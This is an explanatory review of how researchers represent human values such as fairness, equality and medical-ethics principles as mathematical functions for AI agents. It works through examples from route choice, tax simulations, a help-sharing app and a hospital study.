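# Choosing mathematical functions to represent human values in AI agents

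## What it means for a function to represent a value

Value alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in keeping with human values, such as fairness, privacy or a patient's autonomy. Part of the field studies AI agents, which are programs that choose actions on people's behalf, such as picking a route, ranking patients for a transplant or sharing out tasks among volunteers. These agents compare options by calculation, so designers who want an agent to respect fairness need a function, a rule that takes a description of an option and returns a number. The number must be higher for fairer options.

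A designer can represent a value by adding up a few measured quantities, setting a minimum that every option must reach, writing a formula by hand, or training a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers that a computer fits to examples. The general shape of a function, before anyone fits its numbers, is called its functional form.

Research papers often don't explain how they get from the word "value" to a function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. In 82% of the papers, preferences (which of two options people pick) stood in for values. The sample grew out of four well-known papers, most of them about training AI systems on human preferences, so a high share of preference-based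 work is to be expected. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, compared with 89% on whether it treated values as measurable. But these limitations don't easily explain why so many papers treated values as measurable without defining them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to substituting preferences for values, arguing that preferences miss the "thick" content of values, meaning the descriptive detail that a word like "fair" carries in addition to approval.

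### From a label to a number

"Fairness" on its own is a value label, the name of a value before anyone has given it a computable meaning. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes two meanings of fairness that came up in developing uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, and wanted to avoid members who kept asking for help and never offered any. A program can check that balance by counting a member's requests and offers. The developers later found that this meaning did not suit a community that supports older people, because the older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. For them, fairness meant that the volunteers should share the work evenly.

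Suppose an older member asks for help twelve times in a month and offers none. A function that subtracts requests from offers returns −12 for that member. A function that measures how evenly the twelve tasks were divided among the volunteers may return a perfect score. Both functions are labelled "fairness", but an agent that suspends members with low scores would treat the older member very differently depending on which one it used.

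The label of a broader value determines even less about its function. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. Two people are both concerned for the good of the community, but one defends the factory because it brings prosperity and the other opposes it because its pollution does harm. The label "good of the community" therefore does not determine whether the factory's score should be positive or negative.

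### Alignment functions, groundings and value systems

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives separate terms to the parts of the problem, starting with a list of value labels and a set of things to evaluate, which may be actions, outcomes or whole courses of events.

An alignment function, which some authors call a value semantics function, gives each of these things a number for how far it promotes or demotes one value. The alignment functions for all the labels on the list make up the grounding, which gives the labels their meaning in a particular domain. For example, a grounding for road travel could measure sustainability by fuel consumption, but one for hospital purchasing would need a different measure.

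A value system is a person's or agent's overall ranking of the options, given the importance they attach to each value. The ranking covers every pair of options and allows ties. To compute it, the designer needs an aggregation function, which combines an option's scores for the several values into one score. The combined score represents the value system if it puts the options in the same order as the person or agent does. Many combined scores can represent the same value system, because multiplying every score by ten or adding 100 to each doesn't change the order.

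With this division of labour, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society shares roughly the same grounding, and that people differ in how much weight they give to each value. Two travellers who choose different routes would then agree on what sustainability is but disagree on how much it matters. The uHelp communities do not fit this assumption, because they disagreed about what fairness was. The researchers accept that the assumption can fail, for example in multicultural societies, and think it safer in fields such as medicine, where terms like autonomy have a more settled use. If a designer wrongly assumes a shared grounding, the model will represent a difference in meaning as a difference in weights.

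A feature is a measured property of an option that the function takes as input. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use two features for a stretch of road, average travel time and average fuel consumption. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. A car trip is a trajectory in which each situation is a stretch of road and each action is the choice of the next one. A reward function scores single steps of a trajectory, and designers usually add up the scores. If a trip has three stretches with time scores of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.6, its efficiency score is −1.8.

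### A choice between two routes

The same researchers illustrate the definitions with a driver who can go through the city centre or take the highway. The driver values efficiency and sustainability. The alignment function for efficiency scores the time the trip takes, and the one for sustainability scores the fuel it burns. Using more of either is worse, so all the scores are negative and a score nearer to zero is better. The city route is short but congested. The highway takes a little longer and burns much less fuel.

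This driver values efficiency twice as much as sustainability, so the aggregation function is 2x + y, where x is the efficiency score and y is the sustainability score. The last row of the table is an addition to the original example.

| | City route | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency score | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability score | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total by the rule 2x + y | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Total after doubling every efficiency score | −9.2 | −9.6 |

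The highway scores higher, at −5.4 against −5.6, even though it does worse on the value the driver considers more important, because its large saving in fuel outweighs the small loss of time.

Recording time in half-hours instead of hours would double all the efficiency scores, to −3.6 for the city route and −4.2 for the highway. The rule 2x + y would then give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the highway, so the city route would win even though neither the roads nor the driver had changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that aggregation functions need careful interpretation because their results depend on the units of the scores.

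The weight of 2 is an exchange rate that makes one unit of efficiency worth two units of sustainability. The city route is ahead by 0.3 units of efficiency, which are worth 0.6 units of sustainability, but the highway is ahead by 0.8 units of sustainability, so the highway route wins. The city route would need a weight above 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, to win. Doubling the efficiency scores has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 4. Saying that "efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" therefore has no definite meaning without units.

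Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several conflicting aims, know this problem well. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) points out that in methods that take a weighted average, changing the scoring scales can change the ranking of the options even if the weights stay the same. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a UK civil service manual from the Government Analysis Function, describes the usual resulting mistake, in which inexperienced practitioners ask people for weights based on the names of the criteria. People then give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, although the best and worst options may hardly differ in safety.

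The manual rejects such weights as invalid and recommends swing weighting. The practitioner sets the worst level on each criterion to 0 and the best to 100, then asks how much moving from worst to best on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another. If the practitioner takes these levels from the two routes, the city route scores 100 for efficiency and 0 for sustainability, and the highway scores the reverse. The driver's original rule then corresponds to weights of about 43% for efficiency and 57% for sustainability, so a driver who sincerely calls efficiency twice as important is giving sustainability more weight in this choice.

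### Four senses of capturing the meaning

When researchers claim that a function captures the meaning of a value, they may have any of the following in mind:

- Same ranking: the function puts the options in the order in which people put them.
- Same size of differences: the gaps between its scores match how much better people find one option than another.
- Same verdicts on unfamiliar cases: it agrees with people about options that played no part in its design or training.
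- Same reasons or process: it reaches its score from the considerations that people use, in the way they use them.

In the route example, doubling the efficiency scores still puts the city route ahead of the highway, so the two sets of scores are interchangeable as long as efficiency is the only value at stake. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, defines a grounding only by rankings, one for each value. Under that definition, the doubling doesn't change the meaning of efficiency, but it does reverse the driver's overall choice. The 2026 paper has a stricter test, under which two groundings are equivalent only if every permitted weighted sum ranks the options the same way under both. Multiplying the scores for all the values by the same positive number passes this test, as does adding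 a constant to the scores for any value, but doubling the scores for only one value fails it.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows how rankings alone can favour the wrong language model. In its example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B gives slightly better answers on two other questions, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins on more questions, two to one, but model A's total improvement is larger, 100 to 0.4. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" is guaranteed to select the preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. The theorem does not show how often such methods pick the wrong model in practice, which depends on how unequal the improvements are.

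Most current methods fill in the missing sizes with a choice model, an assumed rule by which hidden values produce the choices or ratings that people give. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If option a has the score s(a) and option b has the score s(b), the model gives the probability that a person prefers a as

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

where exp is the exponential function. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. On sustainability alone the highway is ahead of the city route by 0.8, so the model predicts that people asked which route is more sustainable will name the highway 69% of the time. On the driver's original totals the highway is ahead by only 0.2, and the prediction falls to 55%.

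Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, inferring a difference of 0.8 when 69 out of 100 people name the highway. This works only if people choose more consistently when more is at stake, and Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they do. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives about the same difference in value for both. The formula is also very flat near the top of the scale, where a difference of 5 gives 99.3% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Researchers would need to see the same choice repeated hundreds of times to tell these apart, and typical datasets contain each comparison once.

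Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating the number between 0 and 1 as an expert's statement of how much better one trajectory is than another, rather than as a probability of choosing it. This makes the experts' task harder, because they have to state how strong each preference is instead of simply choosing a trajectory.

A function that agrees with a value on familiar cases, even on the size of the differences between options, may not agree with it on new ones. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in language models. They trained four openly available models, one value at a time, on 49 values from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its models. They measured how much each training run changed the model's behavior on 66 values, using more than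 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

The researchers wanted to predict these side effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual effects. Similarity between the models' internal activity on responses that support or oppose each value did much better, at 0.45, though still far below the ceiling of 0.89 that the researchers calculated for such predictions. The experiment measured how training on one value affects others, so it is indirect evidence about whether a function for fairness will judge a new case of fairness correctly. It suggests that designers should not expect to predict from a well-worded definition how a trained system will behave outside its training examples.

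The strictest demand is that a function match people's reasons or reasoning process, and not everyone makes it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their model need not correspond to the way people reason about values, but hypothesise that it can reproduce the outcomes of that reasoning precisely enough. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, want a model to match the reasoning process as well. They study choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney, where some people consider whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A neural network may learn to give the same answers as these people, but someone inspecting it would not find this rule in a readable form.

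Whether it matters that an AI system reasons like a person depends on the use. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between imaginary AI systems that were all equally accurate. One mirrored the reasoning of a thoughtful, informed person, another explained itself truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and another could not truthfully explain its reasoning. A clear majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 domains, including medical resource allocation and bail decisions. People were least likely to have any preference when the system forecast the weather or scheduled meetings. The survey was small and recorded only what people said about imaginary systems. It also assumed equal accuracy, which designers of real systems cannot count on.

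### Why the form of the function matters

A learning method can return only functions in its hypothesis class, the set of functions its designer has made available to it. For example, a hypothesis class might consist of all weighted sums of travel time and fuel consumption. If the function people have in mind is outside the class, which researchers call misspecification, the method will return a different function no matter how much data it receives.

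The kidney example shows that a function's form can prevent it from representing some values. A person might give patients with one dependent and patients with four an equal claim, and put both ahead of patients with none. A weighted sum that takes the number of dependents as a feature must give four dependents four times the credit of one, so no weight can make the two equal while keeping both above zero. A designer can fix this by replacing the number with a yes-or-no feature for whether the patient has dependents, but only after finding out that people judge this way. According to Keswani and colleagues, several projects that learned from people's choices assumed a weighted sum and never tested whether people use one. The 2025 paper on the value systems of societies uses a weighted sum to keep its functions simple and interpretable, which is a sensible engineering reason but not evidence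 about how people combine values.

Restrictive forms have an advantage when data are scarce. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a reward function is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to recover it. If the only features were travel time and fuel, three routes could be enough. The proof assumes that the comparisons state exactly how much better one route is than another and that the true function is a weighted sum. The researchers add that designers generally don't know whether the function is a weighted sum or which trajectories to choose, so they should expect to need many more comparisons. Their result for functions in general is weaker because it covers only the trajectories that appear in the comparisons.

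The form of the function determines how those other trajectories score. Suppose one function for efficiency subtracts one point for every hour of travel, and another does the same for the first three hours but subtracts three points for each hour after that, because long drives exhaust people. The two functions give identical scores to the city route (1.8 hours) and the highway (2.1 hours), but a four-hour mountain road scores −4 under the first and −6 under the second. Comparisons among trips of under three hours cannot show which function is right, and a designer who allowed only weighted sums of time and fuel has already chosen the first.

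## Formulas for single values, written by hand or found by search

A formula is the most open way to represent a value, because anyone can see which features it uses and check whether it gives a sensible answer for a familiar case. Much of the work on formulas for single values comes from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Barcelona. Its researchers first wrote formulas for equality and fairness by hand. They later designed a study in which a computer would search for formulas that match the judgements of doctors and nurses.

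### Values as preferences between states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) treats a value as a preference between states of the world. Its function takes the states before and after an action and returns a number between −1 and 1. The number is positive if a person prefers the new state with respect to that value, negative if they prefer the old one, and zero if they have no preference. Each person can have a different function for the same value.

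The function should use only properties that matter to the value. For example, a function for equality between men and women should depend on whether they receive the same pay and parental leave, but not on whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The researchers give formulas for one case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but don't say how to turn such properties into a number in general.

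In each round of this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gets nothing. The state consists of the players' running totals, x for the first player and y for the second, which become x′ and y′ after the next round. Sierra and colleagues give four formulas for what the first player might mean by "equality":

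- Narrowing the gap: |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)
- Gaining while staying close: (1 − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x, x′)
- Gaining more than the other: (x′ − x) / (2 max(x, x′)) − (y′ − y) / (2 max(y, y′))
- Gaining, whatever happens to the other: (x′ − x) / max(x, x′)

Suppose both players have 12 points. These are the scores that the formulas give to three possible results of the next round:

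| | Both cooperate (18 and 18) | Only the first defects (21 and 12) | Only the second defects (12 and 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the gap | 0 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Gaining while staying close | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gaining more than the other | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gaining, whatever happens to the other | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0 |

Only the gap formula penalises the round in which the first player takes advantage of the second. The other three give it a positive score, although the players started level and ended nine points apart. This is intentional for the last formula, which the researchers meant to represent someone who ignores equality. For the other two, it conflicts with the researchers' own descriptions, even though the formulas have only four inputs. They describe the third formula as favouring personal gain only if equality does not fall, but equality falls in this round and the score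 is still 0.21. They describe the second as favouring more equality as long as the player's own gain is not lower, but it returns 0.24 because it measures how equal the new totals are, not whether they have become more equal.

The researchers then used the formulas to compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that took nothing from a gain of 3, 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 points from a gain of 9. They simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds and averaged the scores over all the rounds. When the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random, the gap formula ranked the incremental tax first and the other two rules equal. Those two tied because a flat tax shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion and the formula measures the gap as a share of the larger total. The formula for pure personal gain ranked no tax first and the incremental tax last. The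 other two formulas ranked all three rules equal. The answer to which tax best promotes equality therefore depends on the formula used.

### Equality and fairness in a simulated tax system

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score a single state instead of comparing two. For equality they use the Gini index, a common measure of inequality in economics. It is the sum of the differences between every two people's incomes (counting each pair twice), divided by twice the average income times the square of the number of people. The index is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has everything. The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini, so it is 1 in the first case and approaches −1 in the second.

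One group of four people might have incomes of 2, 2, 2 and 10, and another might have incomes of 1, 5, 5 and 5. Both groups have a total income of 16.

| | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 1, 5, 5, 5 | Which group is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.375 | 0.1875 | The second |
| Equality score, 1 − 2 × Gini | 0.25 | 0.625 | The second |
| Lowest income | 2 | 1 | The first |
| Highest income divided by lowest | 5 | 5 | Neither |

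The Gini index favours the second group because it takes every gap into account. Each group has three pairs of people with different incomes, but the gaps are 8 in the first group and only 4 in the second. Someone who cares about equality because of what poverty does to people may look instead at the lowest income, which is twice as high in the first group. Someone who worries about the distance between top and bottom will have no preference between the groups. The data are the same in every row, so more accurate income figures would not settle the disagreement. The designer has to decide which of these "equality" should mean.

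In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, a longer version of the same work, Montes and Sierra (2022) explicitly accept this responsibility. They say that equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing chores evenly at home, and that the designer decides which meaning applies. In their simulation, 200 agents start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of them always try to evade tax. In each round, the system collects taxes, catches and fines some of the evaders, invests the money at a 5% return and pays it all out. An agent's tax rate and payment depend on which of five equally large wealth groups it belongs to.

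Fairness here means that tax evaders should end up poor. If p is the share of evaders who finish in the poorest group, the fairness score is 2p − 1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, then searched for the tax rates, payments, detection rate and fine that would maximise each score after ten rounds.

The search found systems that scored very well on its own measures. The best system for equality scored 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025. The best system for fairness scored 0.93, which means that over 96% of evaders ended up in the poorest group. It did this mainly by taxing the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tended to be, at 72% and 66% per round and paying much of the money to the middle group. Most law-abiding agents ended up in the lower half of the original wealth range. This did not lower the score because the formula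 includes only the evaders' position. Even a perfect score is little evidence of how poor law-abiding agents fare, since the poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders.

The equality formula has the opposite problem. The Gini index stays the same if two people swap incomes, so the formula doesn't measure who is rich. Under the best system for equality, the differences in wealth were tiny, but most evaders finished as the richest agents. Montes and Sierra remark that this goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should do. That system scored −0.28 for fairness, while the best system for fairness scored 0.60 for equality.

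These numbers are both on a scale from −1 to 1, but their zero points mean different things. If evaders were spread evenly over the five groups, p would be 0.2 and the fairness score would be −0.6. A neutral score of zero requires half of them to be in the poorest group. The starting distribution has a Gini index of about one third and already scores about 0.33 for equality. Fitting two formulas into the same range does not give them a common unit, just as recording time and fuel as plain numbers did not make them comparable in the example of the driver.

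Montes and Sierra also calculated how much each part of the tax system contributed to its score, by replacing parts with a neutral setting in every combination and averaging the effect. For equality, tax collection contributed 0.50 and no other part more than 0.08. For fairness, detecting evaders, redistributing money and fining evaders each contributed more than 0.4. This method helps a designer see which parts of a system produce its score, but it would not have revealed the harm to law-abiding agents, because it measures success with the same formula.

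### Tying labels to measurable properties

A designer who writes a single formula for fairness has to choose one meaning and discard the rest. Osman and d'Inverno keep several meanings in one diagram, called a value taxonomy. The general label is at the top, with more specific concepts below it and measurable properties at the bottom. For the help-sharing app uHelp, "fairness" branches into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to the single mothers' balanced give and take, and fair treatment leads to the even division of work among volunteers. Fair treatment also leads to fitting reward, the idea that demanding tasks should earn more, but nobody has defined a measurable property for it, so the program cannot yet take it into account.

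Every item in the taxonomy has an importance, for example a number between −1 and 1. In the longer description of the system, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), an algorithm passes importance up and down the taxonomy so that each concept has the average importance of the items directly below it. If a concept has an importance of 0.6 and one of the two items below it has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. The choice of an average follows from three requirements: the order of the items should not matter, items of equal importance should give the concept above them that same importance, and making an item more important should never make the concept above it less important.

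A community adapts the taxonomy by changing the importance of the properties. The community that supports older people sets the importance of both measures of give and take to 0 and of the even division of work to 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno also describe how experience might change a property. An app could first compare how often a member asks for help with how often others choose that member to help. But if someone volunteers and is never chosen, the app would stop them from asking for help. The designer could then add a property that counts offers to help instead.

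The program passes only importance through the hierarchy. It calculates the score for how well a community's behaviour matches its idea of fairness directly from the properties at the bottom. It multiplies each property's degree of satisfaction by its importance, then divides the sum by the number of properties. In the published example, balanced give and take has a satisfaction of 0.5 and an importance of 1, and the even division of work has a satisfaction of 0.9 and an importance of 0.5, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

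Osman and d'Inverno call this a weighted average, but a weighted average would divide by the total importance, 1.5, and give 0.63. Under their formula, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. The score also depends on how the designer handles irrelevant properties. Osman and d'Inverno keep such a property in the taxonomy with an importance of zero, and delete it only to simplify the diagram. If the unused measure of give and take counts as a third property, the score in the example falls from 0.475 to 0.32, even though the community's behaviour and idea of fairness have not changed.

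The property for give and take has a more serious problem. Osman and d'Inverno say it should express that people do not ask for more help than they offer. However, the formula in both papers requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction increases with this ratio. If the highest possible ratio is 5, someone who asked for help twelve times and offered it four times has a ratio of 3 and a satisfaction of 0.5. Someone who asked four times and offered twelve times gets −0.67. The formula therefore rewards the behaviour that the single mothers wanted to discourage. It is also undefined for a member who never offers help, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

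This is probably a slip, and inverting the fraction would fix the direction. Someone can find the error in a minute by trying the formula on two imaginary members. The same reversal would be much harder to spot in a neural network, because a designer would have to notice it from the network's behaviour.

The property for the even division of work depends on a limit that the designer sets, and no such check can settle what that limit should be. The program measures how far the distribution of tasks is from a perfectly even one and compares this distance with the limit. If the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, the satisfaction is 0.5. If the limit is 0.05 and the greatest possible distance is 1, the same distribution gets about −0.05. Whether the volunteers' workload counts as fair therefore depends on a limit that the community may never have discussed.

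### Formulas for medical values

Doctors already work with four established values: beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly). In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues worked with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to find formulas for these values. They follow the bioethicist Robert Veatch in distinguishing consequence-based values, which depend on what happens to the patient, from duty-based values, which depend on whether the action itself is acceptable. Beneficence and non-maleficence are consequence-based, while autonomy and justice are duty-based.

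For a consequence-based value, the function compares the patient's state before and after treatment. Three doctors helped choose 13 criteria, including frailty, expected survival, independence in daily life, cognitive decline and discomfort, that apply to patients with any diagnosis. The simplest version of the function subtracts the new level of each criterion from the old one and adds up the differences. If discomfort falls from 3 to 1 and frailty rises from 2 to 3, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the treatment promotes the value.

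This works only if lower numbers are better on every criterion and the scales have similar ranges. One criterion is an index from 0 to 8 for complex activities such as shopping and managing money, where higher is better. The designer would have to reverse this index and shrink its range so that it doesn't outweigh discomfort, which has only three levels. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges need careful design.

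Another difficulty with a plain sum is that if the formulas for beneficence and non-maleficence add up the same changes, they will always agree. They then cannot reproduce the doctors' judgement in a real case from the hospital. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, an earlier paper from the same project by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes a frail 73-year-old patient with less than six months to live. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable, although the procedure was not considered useful. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice. To match that judgement, a formula for non-maleficence would have to count what got worse without letting improvements elsewhere cancel it out.

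For a duty-based value, the function scores how well an action satisfies a set of norms, which are rules about what people may or must do. The doctors identified three norms for autonomy:

- The patient must know what will follow from accepting or refusing treatment, unless they prefer not to know.
- The medical team must respect the patient's wishes about treatment.
- Nobody may coerce or persuade the patient to accept or refuse treatment.

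The medical team reports 1 for each norm it has respected and 0 for each it has not. A program could not easily determine this, because it would have to interpret consent forms and conversations. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest giving each norm a weight and adding up the weights of the norms the team respected. With equal weights, a team that coerced a patient but respected the other two norms would score 0.67.

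This fits poorly with their own account of duty-based values, in which misinforming a patient is never acceptable as far as autonomy is concerned. Multiplying the three numbers would represent that view better, because a single 0 makes the product 0. The sum and the product use the same inputs and are equally simple. They agree when the team respects all the norms or none, so only cases with one or two violations can show which matches the doctors' idea of autonomy.

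The three variables also don't fully measure the norms. They record whether the patient understood the instructions, received information about the possible treatments, and decided without pressure, but not whether the team then did what the patient wanted. Suppose a well-informed patient freely refuses an operation and the surgeon operates anyway. All three variables would be 1, so any formula that uses only these variables, including one found by search, would treat the case like one in which the surgeon respected the refusal.

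Justice was even harder to express as a formula, because judging whether one patient's treatment is just requires comparing it with the treatment of similar patients, and the researchers could not identify suitable variables or norms. The project therefore had no formula or inputs for justice, although Osman and d'Inverno report that three doctors at the hospital agreed in ranking it first of the four values, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence.

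### From conversations to questionnaires

The talks with the three doctors took place over several months in 2023 and 2024. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say the talks produced clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but their paper gives only the general form and leaves the exact functions to be found. Because the talks took a lot of time and the result would have represented the views of three people, the researchers designed a questionnaire study. They expected medical staff to find it easier to judge a concrete case than to define a value, and other hospitals could repeat the study and compare results.

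The study starts with 75 real cases. Five medical professionals each review 15 of them, looking for actions that might promote one value and demote another, and note which criteria matter to the conflict. The researchers then change these criteria to produce about 150 realistic synthetic cases. Comparing two cases that differ in only one criterion can show whether that criterion affects people's judgement.

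Ten doctors and nurses then work through the synthetic cases in two phases. In the first, each sees 15 cases with the diagnosis and predicts how a particular action will change the patient's state. In the second, each sees 45 different cases with the predicted changes but without the diagnosis. For each of the four values, they say whether the action promotes it, demotes it or does not affect it, or that they don't know. Three people assess every case, which makes 450 assessments.

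Separating the phases is a good idea because it keeps a person's medical forecast apart from their judgement about values. The researchers and the doctors they work with believe that the diagnosis does not matter to these judgements once the criteria are known, and they hope that including varied diagnoses will help to test this. But the second phase hides the diagnosis from participants, so it cannot show whether knowing it would have changed their judgements.

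The choice of cases also limits the study's possible findings. If the five reviewers overlook a criterion, the synthetic cases may not vary it enough to reveal its effect. Because the cases focus on conflicts between values, a formula that fits them may work less well for routine care, where most decisions are made.

### How the search works

The computer builds candidate formulas from a simple grammar, a set of rules for which expressions are allowed. A formula is a chain of variables and whole numbers joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. An evolutionary search tries out formulas, keeps those that do well and varies them to produce new ones. It looks for the formula f with the highest value of

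Aff(f) − λ × Comp(f)

where Aff(f) measures how closely the formula's results agree with the participants' answers, Comp(f) is the number of arithmetic operations in the formula, and λ sets the penalty for each operation. The answers count as 1 for "promoted", 0 for "not affected" and −1 for "demoted". Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the formula's results and these numbers. They must mean the error with a minus sign in front of it, since otherwise the search would look for the formula that fits worst.

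The size of the penalty, λ, can determine which formula is selected. Suppose one formula has an average error of 0.30 and uses two operations, and another has an average error of 0.22 and uses six. The longer formula is selected if λ is below 0.02, and the shorter one if λ is above it. A hospital that sets λ high will get a definition of beneficence that is easier to read but agrees less well with its staff. The paper does not propose a value for λ.

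The error measure also determines the result when people disagree. If two people say that an action promotes beneficence (1) and one says that it demotes it (−1), a result of 1 has a smaller total error than a compromise of 0.33 (2 against 2.67). The search therefore tends to return the majority's view, even though the researchers describe the result as the point of view of the whole group. With squared error, the compromise would have the smaller total.

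The paper describes a plan and reports no fitted formula, so it doesn't show how well the search performs. But its rules already have several problems, most obviously that the grammar lets a formula use the participant's own answer as a variable. The formula "the score equals the participant's answer" has no error and no operations, so no other formula can beat it, whatever the penalty. It would also be useless for a new case, which has no answer yet. This looks like a mistake in the notation, and removing the answer from the list of inputs would fix it.

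The treatment of categories is harder to fix. The grammar does arithmetic on whole numbers, so each category needs a number. Independence in daily activities, for example, has five bands: 0–20%, 21–60%, 61–90%, 91–99% and 100%. If the bands are numbered from 0 to 4, a patient who improves from 99% to 100% and one who improves from 30% to 80% both gain one point, though doctors may consider the second improvement far more important. A formula could correct for this with extra operations, but the penalty counts against them. A separate yes-or-no variable for each band would avoid the assumption that all steps are equal, but would require many more variables.

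The grammar also has no "if", no "greater than", and no maximum or minimum, so it cannot directly express a threshold, such as a rule that discomfort counts only when it is high. Arithmetic can imitate a threshold when a criterion has very few levels. If discomfort d has the levels 0, 1 and 2, the expression d × d / 2 − d / 2 gives 0, 0 and 1, but it uses four operations for a very simple rule. The index of complex activities has nine levels, and reproducing a threshold on it exactly with addition, subtraction and multiplication takes an eighth-degree polynomial, which the penalty would almost certainly rule out. The search would then return a smooth approximation, even if every participant had a clear cut-off in mind.

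Non-maleficence raises the same issue. A natural formula for it would add up only the changes in criteria that got worse, which means taking the maximum of each change and zero. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues left out maximum and minimum to keep the search small, but name them as possible additions. Including them from the start would make sense for this value in particular.

Keeping the search small is a reasonable aim. A formula for beneficence can use 13 criteria before treatment and 13 after it. Even without whole numbers, the grammar allows about 29 million chains with three operations. Many are equivalent, but with so many candidates and only 150 cases, some formulas will fit the answers partly by luck. Testing the selected formula on cases not used in the search would help to reveal this, but the published design does not include such a test.

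### Learned rules and searched programs

In 2006, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented MedEthEx, a program that learned medical ethics from cases. It dealt with a patient who refuses treatment, where a health worker must either accept the decision or challenge it by trying again to change the patient's mind. Each option was scored with whole numbers from −2 to 2 for how far it violated or satisfied autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. From a few cases with agreed answers, the program learned the rule that the worker should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

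This rule consists of the kind of cut-offs that the hospital's grammar leaves out. MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that cover the correct examples and exclude the incorrect ones. The Andersons' later system, GenEth (2014), applied the same approach to other areas, such as reminding patients to take medication. Five ethicists who were given questions from several areas agreed with the system's answers about 88% of the time.

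The older programs had an easier task in one respect. People gave MedEthEx the scores for beneficence and autonomy, and the program learned what to do when they conflicted. The hospital study is an attempt to learn the scores themselves from facts such as frailty and discomfort. MedEthEx's success suggests that a grammar with cut-offs can produce short rules that doctors could read and dispute, but it does not show that a search can find an alignment function for beneficence.

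Language models now make it practical to search through whole programs instead of arithmetic expressions. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies in simple learning tasks. A computer scored each program against the recorded choices and gave the best ones back to the language model to improve. The resulting programs predicted the choices better than the leading models scientists had written by hand.

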